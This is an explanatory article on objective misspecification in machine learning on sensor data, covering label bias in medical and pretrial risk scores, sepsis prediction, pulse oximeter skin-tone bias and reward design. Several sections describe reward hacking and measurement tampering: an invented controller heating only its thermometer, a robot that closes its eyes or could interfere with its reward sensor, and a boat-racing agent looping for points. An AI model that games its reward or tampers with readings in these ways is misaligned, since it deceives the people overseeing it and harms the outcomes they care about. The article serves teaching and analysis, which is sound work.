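# Objective misspecification in machine learning on sensor data

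## From sensor readings to an optimised objective

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the quantity a machine-learning system is trained to optimise and the outcome its designers want. It arises because training requires a number, and most outcomes people care about do not come as numbers. For example, a grower may want a healthy crop but have only temperature readings. Designers therefore choose something they can measure, and training adjusts the system to optimise it, which may not improve the outcome they wanted.

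Between the wish and the result lies a chain:

intended goal → sensor reading → label or reward → objective → learned rule → deployed behaviour

The intended goal is the outcome the designers want, which they can seldom measure in full. Sensors and record-keeping turn part of the world into readings. Designers use these readings to derive either a label, the recorded value that a predictive model should reproduce, or a reward, a number that scores what an acting system has just done. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. The objective is the quantity, computed from the labels or rewards, that training raises or lowers. Training produces a learned rule. The deployed behaviour is what that rule does in use, where conditions may differ from those in training.

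Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, use a shorter chain of three levels. Their example is a robot that moves a mug. The "ideal specification" is what the designer has in mind, which is for the mug to arrive in reasonable time without anything breaking. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes down, perhaps with a bonus for keeping clear of other objects and a penalty for slowness. The "revealed specification" is what the robot does in use, and it typically differs from both. The longer chain is more useful for systems that run on sensor data, because many errors can arise in measuring the world and recording it as a number, before anyone writes a formula.

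### Supervised learning

In supervised learning the designers start with a dataset of n examples, each of which pairs an input x, such as an image, with a label y. A model f turns inputs into predictions, and a loss function ℓ gives each prediction a score that is large when the prediction is far from the label. The objective is the average:

L = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

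L is the mean loss over all examples, where the loss ℓ scores each prediction against its label. Training changes the model's internal numbers step by step to lower L. For yes-or-no questions, a common choice of ℓ is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90 per cent and 2.30 if it is 10 per cent.

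This formula measures error only against the label y. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, and the model gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The problem was that the model imitated past hiring, and a lower loss would have made it do so more closely.

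Researchers usually judge a predictive model by other numbers than its loss. Suppose that a camera watches 1,000 greenhouse plants, of which 20 are diseased, and that a model gives each plant a score and raises an alarm above some threshold:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 out of 114, or 14 per cent. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random diseased plant above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends on the full range of scores, so a table for one threshold does not normally determine it. But if the model gave only two scores, alarm and no alarm, and ties counted as half, the AUROC calculated from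 the table would be 0.85.

A model with a respectable AUROC of 0.85 can therefore raise alarms that are wrong about six times in seven, because healthy plants are so common. If disease spread to 200 of the plants and the model scored sick and healthy ones as before, the positive predictive value would rise to 67 per cent and the AUROC would not change. Both measures also assume that the labels are correct. If whoever labelled the photographs mistook dust for blight, a model that makes the same mistake will do well on both.

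### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is for systems that act. At each step the system receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward. The reward function is the rule that produces that number, and the policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. The objective is the expected total reward:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, E is the average over everything left to chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest value of J. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) follows a common convention and writes s for "a state or observation". Using one letter for both is convenient, but it hides a difference that matters a great deal for sensor data, where the state is how the world is and the observation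 is what the instruments report.

The other difference from supervised learning is that actions change later readings. A controller with a heater can change a thermometer's reading, whereas a model that reads X-rays cannot change the X-ray it is given.

### A greenhouse with one thermometer

In an invented example, growers who want healthy plants install a controller that reads a thermometer and a clock and sets a heater. They define its reward as r = −|m − 22|, where m is the thermometer reading in degrees Celsius, so the reward includes no measure of plant health. A reading of 22 earns the maximum reward of 0, and readings of 19 and 25 both earn −3.

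The controller's reward depends on temperature rather than plant health. If the irrigation pump fails, the controller can hold 22 degrees for a week and receive the maximum reward while the crop dies. This is an example of reward misspecification, in which the reward function ranks outcomes differently from the intended goal. Here, it ranks dead plants at 22 degrees above thriving ones at 19.

The thermometer also hangs beside the heater, so it measures the temperature of one corner, which the growers mistook for the temperature of the whole greenhouse. If the air there is six degrees warmer than at the far benches, where most of the plants are, a reading of 22 degrees means the air around those plants is at 16.

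Worse, the heater can warm the thermometer alone. Short bursts keep the pocket of air around the instrument at 22 degrees while the rest of the house goes cold. A small pocket is easier to hold steady than a large room, so training may well arrive at this policy even if fuel is free. This is measurement tampering, changing the readings to indicate success without achieving it. It is also reward hacking, the broader term for behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the intended goal. Tampering is harder to correct for than bad placement. The growers could subtract the offset beside the heater if it were always six degrees, but a correction worked out beforehand no longer holds once the policy's own actions create the gap.

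Finally, training ran from April to October, when the heat from a brief burst at dusk lasted all night, and the policy learned to rely on the time of day. In January the heat from the same burst is gone by nine o'clock, the reading drops to 8 degrees and the reward falls with it. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. The policy used the time of day as a shortcut, a feature that worked in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.

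### From monetary policy to cleaning robots

The worry about proxies is older than machine learning. Charles Goodhart (1997), in the memoir *Whither Now?*, recalls arriving at the Bank of England in 1968 and estimating how the public's demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct controls on credit, which it did in 1971. Banks then competed hard for deposits, the money supply grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the equation that failed worst was the one for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He made this into a "jocular footnote" at a conference in Australia in 1975, saying that when a government relies on a statistical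 regularity for control, the regularity collapses. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar version in 1997, that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably described this problem first, in formulations that go back to 1969. He held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In one of his examples, a schooling experiment in Texarkana paid contractors by their pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to the test.

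Goodhart's banks and Campbell's contractors were people responding to incentives, but machine learning can produce the same effect without anything resembling a motive. A procedure that tries many policies and keeps the ones with higher scores can end up with a policy that directs bursts of heat at the thermometer. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, build on an earlier list of at least four distinct mechanisms known as Goodhart's law, and there are now formal results on when optimising a proxy harder does damage.

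*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) treats objective misspecification as an engineering problem. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If designers reward bleach use because heavy use goes with good cleaning, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. According to the paper, a robot can confirm the state of an office only through imperfect perception, so designers often end up rewarding the perceived state. Even an abstract reward also has to be computed somewhere physical, "such as a sensor or a set of transistors", which a capable enough system could interfere with.

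They also addressed the obvious objection that each bad objective is just one designer's mistake and needs no general theory. They answered that the same few causes recur across very different systems. The paper was mainly a research agenda and offered little experimental evidence for this claim. They conceded that in the relatively simple systems of 2016 such faults might not occur, or that developers could correct them without much harm.

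### A wrong objective, or a right one badly learned

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often, so that the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns poorly because it has too little data or an inadequate model. The dead crop at 22 degrees is a case of a wrong objective, and the January failure is a case of poor learning.

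Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a clear example of poor learning from a correct reward. They trained a system on CoinRun, a simple video game in which reaching a coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the system generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles competently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term for cases where a system competently pursues an unintended goal despite a correct specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still divides the field into goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

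Langosco and colleagues also give a test, which is to score the unwanted behaviour with the reward function as written. A high score suggests that the reward function is wrong, while a low score suggests goal misgeneralisation if the system is still acting competently. Heating only the thermometer scores high. The behaviour on the January night scores low, though it is debatable whether a policy that just turns on the heater at dusk is competent enough to count as pursuing a goal.

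The test works well when the reward is a few lines of code, because anyone can run the code on a new situation. It works less well when people supply the reward. Suppose a grower looks at the plants through a camera each evening and presses a button if they seem well, and is always right during training. Later the controller learns to switch on a green lamp at inspection time. The training record fits two descriptions of what happened. Either the system badly learned the objective "healthy, in the opinion of a careful grower", or it perfectly learned the wrong objective, "the button is pressed".

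The choice of training data also blurs the border. The objective in supervised learning is an average over a dataset, and in reinforcement learning it is an average over the situations that arise in training. A designer who leaves out winter has in effect given it a weight of zero, which one can reasonably call a mistake in the objective. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. This changed the average that training maximised without changing the rule for awarding points.

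There is also no settled way to classify tampering. Amodei and colleagues treat it as a case of wrong objectives, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The latter paper adds that both faults can occur in one system. This seems right, so it is unwise to expect every accident to fit only one category.

Even when the data do not shift, an objective that matches the designers' priorities exactly can be a poor one to train on. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the loss uses that weight and there are only two classes, the best prediction is 92 per cent when the true probability of pneumonia is 10 per cent, and 99 per cent when it is 50 per cent.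 Large differences in risk between patients barely change the output, so the model gains little by learning to tell them apart.

Models trained on the weighted loss had an average weighted loss of 0.805 over five runs. Models trained on the ordinary loss, with the weights applied to their predictions afterwards, averaged 0.749, about 7 per cent lower. For another lung finding, infiltration, the advantage was only 1.4 per cent, and the final yes-or-no decisions were no better. Still, training on the ordinary loss worked better, even though the weighted loss accurately expressed what the designers wanted.

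The distinction matters mainly when someone has to choose a fix. Adding data from a few cold months may well fix a policy trained without any examples of frost, but it won't correct for a thermometer that hangs beside the heater or a reward that leaves out water.

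## Labels and readings that stand in for what is wanted

When a predictive model's label is a convenient substitute for the outcome people care about, the model also learns whatever separates the two. Researchers call a systematic difference of this kind label bias. For each case i, the label is a sum:

yᵢ = y*ᵢ + eᵢ

Here y* is the wanted outcome, y is the recorded label and e is the error in the record. If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label, the best prediction for cases with inputs x is their average label:

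f(x) = E[y | x] = E[y* | x] + E[e | x]

Random errors, such as those of a clerk who types values too high as often as too low, cancel out, and the last term is zero. If the average error differs between kinds of cases, the last term remains and the model learns it too.

Suppose the greenhouse growers want to predict how many leaves on each plant have blight, and they train a model on counts that workers make from the aisle. Plants on both the front and back benches average ten blighted leaves, but from the aisle the workers see an average of only six on the back plants. Counts for the back plants have a standard deviation of 5, so the average of 100 counts typically lands within about 0.5 of six, and the average of 10,000 within about 0.05. More data makes the estimate more precise, but it stays about four leaves too low. Testing the model on new plants won't reveal the error, because the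 workers count those from the aisle too.

### Medical spending in place of medical need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so many systems use commercial software to score each patient's risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used product. Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to its inputs, scores and training label, as well as records of what later happened to the patients.

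The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The developer left race out of the inputs and used each patient's total medical spending over the year as the label.

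The scores looked fair when checked against the cost label. In the top 5 per cent of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the scores looked clearly unfair when checked against health, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed worse health among Black patients, which matters because a count of diagnoses depends partly on who gets to see a doctor.

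The error e here is the gap between what patients need and what insurers spend on them. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted spending perfectly would still understate how ill Black patients were.

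To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated swapping White patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it whenever the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

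That figure describes a world without the gap in health, and changing the label achieved less. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, all without race as an input, and looked at who fell into the top 3 per cent:

| Training label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
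| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training on chronic conditions instead of total spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but made the model somewhat less accurate at finding the most expensive people. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's aims, and the manufacturer could reasonably argue that one of them was to save money.

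The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Because the inputs and the training method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. The test used existing records, so it does not show whether patients became healthier.

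Doctors, by contrast, corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level of score would have made it 26.9 per cent.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) proved in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that the usual advice to give a predictive model every available input can fail when the label is biased. People give this advice because they expect training to ignore inputs that do not help.

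In the greenhouse example, a model that is given each plant's bench position predicts ten blighted leaves at the front, which is right, and six at the back, which is four too few. Without that input, and with equal numbers of plants on each bench, it predicts eight everywhere and is off by two. The average squared error is 8 with bench position and 4 without it, because bench position carries information about the workers' counting errors but none about blight.

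The general result compares a simple model, which predicts the label from inputs X, with a fuller one that also uses an input Z. It holds if, among cases with the same X, the fuller model's predictions have a zero or negative covariance with the true outcome, which means that higher predictions do not go with higher true values. The simple model then has a mean squared error on the true outcome that is at least as low. The proof starts by expanding the error of a prediction ŷ:

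E[(ŷ − y*)²] = E[y*²] + E[ŷ²] − 2E[ŷy*]

The first term is the same for both models. The second is at least as large for the fuller model, because Z spreads that model's predictions out around those of the simple model. The third term can make up for this only if the extra spread follows the true outcome. When the fuller prediction is linear in Z, this means developers should leave Z out if, among cases with the same X, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

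Zanger-Tishler and colleagues apply this to the tools that US judges use when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. The tools should estimate future offending, but developers train them to predict future arrests. Of two people with equally long arrest records, the one who lives where police patrol more heavily has probably committed fewer offences. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably also commit fewer in future, yet police are more likely to arrest them again. A model trained on arrests therefore raises that person's score because of their neighbourhood, when it should lower it.

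Their equations show how large the effect can be. Suppose neighbourhood has no direct effect on behaviour, and the other links have the strength the paper gives them, 0.4. On a scale where guessing the average for everyone has a mean squared error of 1, adding neighbourhood lowers the error in predicting arrests from 0.95 to 0.84. But it raises the error in predicting behaviour from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than guessing the average.

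The evidence from real data is more limited. For 25,918 felony cases in one US county, the researchers had arrest data but had to simulate offending, since nobody records all of it. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, but hurt when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The data cannot show which assumption is true.

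Their medical example is stronger because it has a better measure of need to check against. Using a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, they trained two models to predict spending. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. Whatever the size of the programme, the model with fewer inputs selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

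The same paper proves that if the error is independent of the inputs, extra inputs do no harm and usually help, so these results don't justify small models in general. Dropping inputs is also a worse remedy than getting a better label, and is useful mainly when nobody can get one.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 was a logistic regression, which combined weighted inputs, including orders for antibiotics, into a risk score from 0 to 100.

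Those orders help to predict the label, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the orders gives the doctor little new information. Researchers call this label leakage. Version 1 also did poorly in independent tests. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study in which that version missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

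Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the model's accuracy came after doctors had acted. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. As signs that doctors had recognised it, they took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. They then scored the same model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off:

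| Predictions included | AUROC | Alarms that were correct | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

By the last measure, the model did slightly worse than guessing. The timing matters because in 84.8 per cent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

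Kamran and colleagues suspect that the antibiotic input was partly to blame, but they could not remove it to check because the model is proprietary. An earlier cut-off also leaves less data and makes the task harder. For comparison, they built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinicians' orders among its inputs. Its AUROC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Leakage therefore probably explains some of the fall in Epic's model, but not all of it.

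Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. Version 2 also improved on the older model's main weakness, still scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers moved the cut-off back to the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

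Most of its alarms are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of alarms were correct. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, but only 1.8 per cent of the encounters analysed there involved sepsis, and 20 per cent of alarms were correct. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a higher sepsis rate, 6.4 per cent, and 26 per cent of alarms were correct. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases also ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a threshold that works in one hospital may be badly wrong in another.

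The results also leave out some of the hardest patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. This removed 9.8 to 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Using one score for each stay, as most studies do, they got an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5 per cent of alarms were correct. For patients who developed sepsis, that method takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, a window that can only be identified afterwards. When they checked each hour whether sepsis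 followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and 4 per cent of alarms were correct. Wong and colleagues ran a similar analysis with a 12-hour window and got higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.85. Local tuning may account for part of the difference.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### A sepsis label that depends on treatment

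Even a perfect score in these tests would not show that a model detects every case of sepsis, because the labels can miss some. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, standard criteria that require signs of organ failure together with a suspected infection. Researchers infer the suspicion from a record of a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis every doctor missed therefore count as not having it, and if the model warns about one of them, the warning counts as a false alarm.

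Alerts can also alter the label. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count toward the criteria for sepsis and so make the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after version 2 was introduced. In the Boston test, clinicians did not see the model's scores, so the scores could not influence what they ordered. The AUROC there was 0.86 by the usual method, within the range at the other sites, which is some evidence against serious inflation.

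Patients can also meet the Sepsis-3 criteria hours after clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria. A model that warned exactly four hours before the criteria were met would give its warning three hours after the average time at which these clinicians recommended antibiotics.

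Some datasets partly allow for this delay. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes a public dataset from a 2019 competition in which the label turns positive six hours before the estimated onset. But the delay varies between patients, and moving every label by the same amount can correct only an average delay.

Seven hours may also be too high as a general figure. It comes from only eight cases, and sepsis is easier to recognise in a written summary than on a busy ward. In the Michigan records, where the definition of sepsis was somewhat different, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the criteria were met, though a quarter came more than 11 hours before. The error is in the same direction in both studies, but its size is much less certain.

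### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Sometimes the error is already in the sensor reading. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and near-infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two wavelengths differently from blood that does not, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also affects the light that reaches the detector.

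Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five pulse oximeter models that the National Health Service in England had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with arterial blood samples taken at the same time. They measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had used race as a rough guide to it.

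On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. The health service told patients to seek help at a reading of 94 per cent or below and to go to an emergency department at 92 or below. Many patients are close to these thresholds, where a small shift changes the advice. When the true level was 92 or below, the devices read above 94 in 7.6 to 62.2 per cent of cases for patients with dark skin and 1.2 to 26.9 per cent for patients with light skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common on dark skin, as expected when readings are too high.

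Martin and colleagues tested devices, and the implications of their results for a machine-learning model depend on how the model uses the reading. If developers train a model to predict low oxygen from other vital signs and take the label from an oximeter, the label error varies with skin tone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem implies that adding skin tone as an input would then make the predictions worse if otherwise similar patients have the same true oxygen level regardless of skin tone.

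If the label comes from arterial blood and the oximeter reading is only an input, the advice reverses, because skin tone can then help the model learn how far to adjust each reading. Without skin tone or something closely related, the model can learn only an average adjustment, which is too small for patients with dark skin and too large for those with light skin.

Better sensors could remove the problem at its source. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) attribute the bias to light sources that emit a spread of wavelengths, and argue that single-wavelength light could minimise it. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, found almost no difference by skin tone with a laser device. The device was a prototype not approved for clinical use, and better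 devices will not correct the readings already in hospital databases.

### How to audit a label

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictive models. In 66 of them, the researchers treated a proxy as the real outcome and assumed that decisions did not affect it.

Past decisions often affect the outcomes that are recorded. If a doctor treats a patient early enough to prevent organ failure, the record shows no sepsis, and a model trained on it learns that such patients are at low risk. Sometimes there is no outcome to record. A court can observe whether the people it releases commit new offences, but not whether those it detained would have done so. An audit therefore has to consider how past decisions affected the data, as well as whether the outcome was measured correctly.

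The easiest check is a thought experiment known as the Oracle Test, in which designers ask what would still worry them if a model could predict the label perfectly. When the label is medical spending, the problem is immediately clear, because a perfect forecast of spending is not a forecast of need. But the test depends on someone thinking of the right worry, and it doesn't estimate how much harm the label does.

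Developers can also train a model on one proxy and test it against several others, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. Obermeyer and colleagues' three models all predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well, yet the share of Black patients in the top group varied almost twofold, so an audit has to compare groups of people as well as average scores. Even then, it can miss an error that the proxies share. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have both low spending and few diagnoses, so both records can understate how ill that person is.

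When no better measure exists, analysts can ask how large the label error would have to be to overturn a conclusion, or add a known error to artificial data and test whether their method still works. Both checks depend on assumptions about the real error. If the artificial error has a different pattern from the real one, a good result can create false confidence.

The most direct check is to collect a better measurement for a sample of cases, as Martin and colleagues did with arterial blood. A sample far too small to train a model can still reveal a bias if it includes enough of the people whose labels are likely to be wrong, which is why Martin and colleagues deliberately over-represented patients with darker skin. For sepsis, the usual reference is a doctor's review of each record, but this is slow, and experts still disagree about how to define sepsis. For criminal offending, there may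 be no reference measurement to collect.

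## Reward functions with missing terms, wrong weights and loopholes

Labels usually come from existing records, but designers often write a reward function themselves, as a formula. Many of these formulas are weighted sums:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is something the designer can measure at that step, such as a car's speed or whether it has hit anything, and each weight w sets how much that measurement counts toward the reward. A designer can leave out a quantity that matters, give one the wrong weight, measure the wrong quantity, or measure the right one in too few places. Because the objective adds up rewards over time, a policy may also learn to collect the same bonus repeatedly.

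### Errors in the terms and weights

Leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the best policy will sacrifice any amount of the missing quantity for the smallest gain in another. This is why the greenhouse controller can hold 22 degrees while the crop dies of thirst. A missing term may also be harmless until conditions change. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that the first researchers to train racing agents could simply reward fast laps, because there were no other cars on the track. With opponents, they needed more complex rewards to account for the rules of motor racing.

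Wrong weights are harder to spot than missing terms because the formula includes every term it should. Suppose the growers subtract w points per unit of fuel, and each degree of warming takes two units of fuel per step. Bringing the reading one degree closer to 22 then gains 1 point and loses 2w. At w = 0.49 the best policy heats all the way to 22, and at w = 0.51 it never turns on the heater. This switch is abrupt because both terms are linear. If the growers squared the temperature error, the best reading would be w degrees below 22, so a small mistake in the weight would have a small effect.

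*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes three types of error, the first of which is misweighting. In another, the "ontological" error, the reward captures the right concept with the wrong quantity, such as average speed in place of journey time. In an invented example, 20 cars are travelling on a highway at 25 metres per second and one is waiting to merge. If it merges and everyone slows to 23, the average speed is 23. If it stops on the ramp for good, the average is 23.8, which is higher even though one car never arrives.

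Their last type is an error of scope, in which the reward measures the right thing in too few places or at too few times. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a traffic controller can raise its score by pushing congestion onto local streets. A reward based on the thermometer beside the greenhouse heater has the same fault.

### The boat race and the animated flowers

OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known loophole, found by an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players can score points by hitting targets along the course. According to the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, the agent found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and circled there endlessly, hitting them. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored more than it could have by completing the course normally.

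Adding a bonus for finishing may not stop the circling if the bonus is too small. Suppose a loop takes 10 steps and gives 1 point at the end, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Endless circling then has a discounted return of about 9.6 points. A bonus of 20 points for finishing 100 steps from now is worth only 7.4 after discounting, so the best policy would still be to circle. The bonus would have to be about 26 points to make finishing the better choice, and more if the targets gave more points.

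*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a game agent that was rewarded for new screen images. The agent stood and watched animated flowers. Counting new images is a sensible proxy for exploration as long as the picture changes only when the player goes somewhere, but an animation keeps changing the picture while the player stands still.

Their collection has 26 such anecdotes from machine-learning research, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. The compilers mostly left out staged tests of whether a system will misbehave, so most of the cases come from ordinary research. But they chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often a reward goes wrong.

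### Potential-based shaping

Designers add intermediate rewards because a policy rewarded only for the final outcome gets no information about which actions bring it closer until it has reached that outcome. This is called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's targets as a shaping reward and warns that shaping can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based".

Suppose the greenhouse growers add 2 points for each degree the reading moves closer to 22, with no penalty for moving away. Holding 22 degrees earns nothing, but if the controller lets the reading slip to 21 and then brings it back, it loses 1 point for the error and gains 2 for the recovery. It can therefore keep gaining points by repeating this cycle.

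Potential-based shaping removes this profit by charging for every retreat. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first is left. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gets the same total from shaping, and the policies' ranking does not change. In the greenhouse, the growers could set Φ to −2 times the distance from 22 degrees. Slipping from 22 to 21 then subtracts 2γ points. Returning one step later adds 2 points, which are worth 2γ at the time of the slip, so the cycle earns nothing.

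The result depends on several conditions:

- The potential depends on the state, and not on the action that the policy chose.
- The bonus uses the same discount factor as the objective.
- In runs that never end, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, so that the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero.
- In runs that end, the potential is zero in every final state. Otherwise a car that crashes close to its destination could keep the points for having got there.

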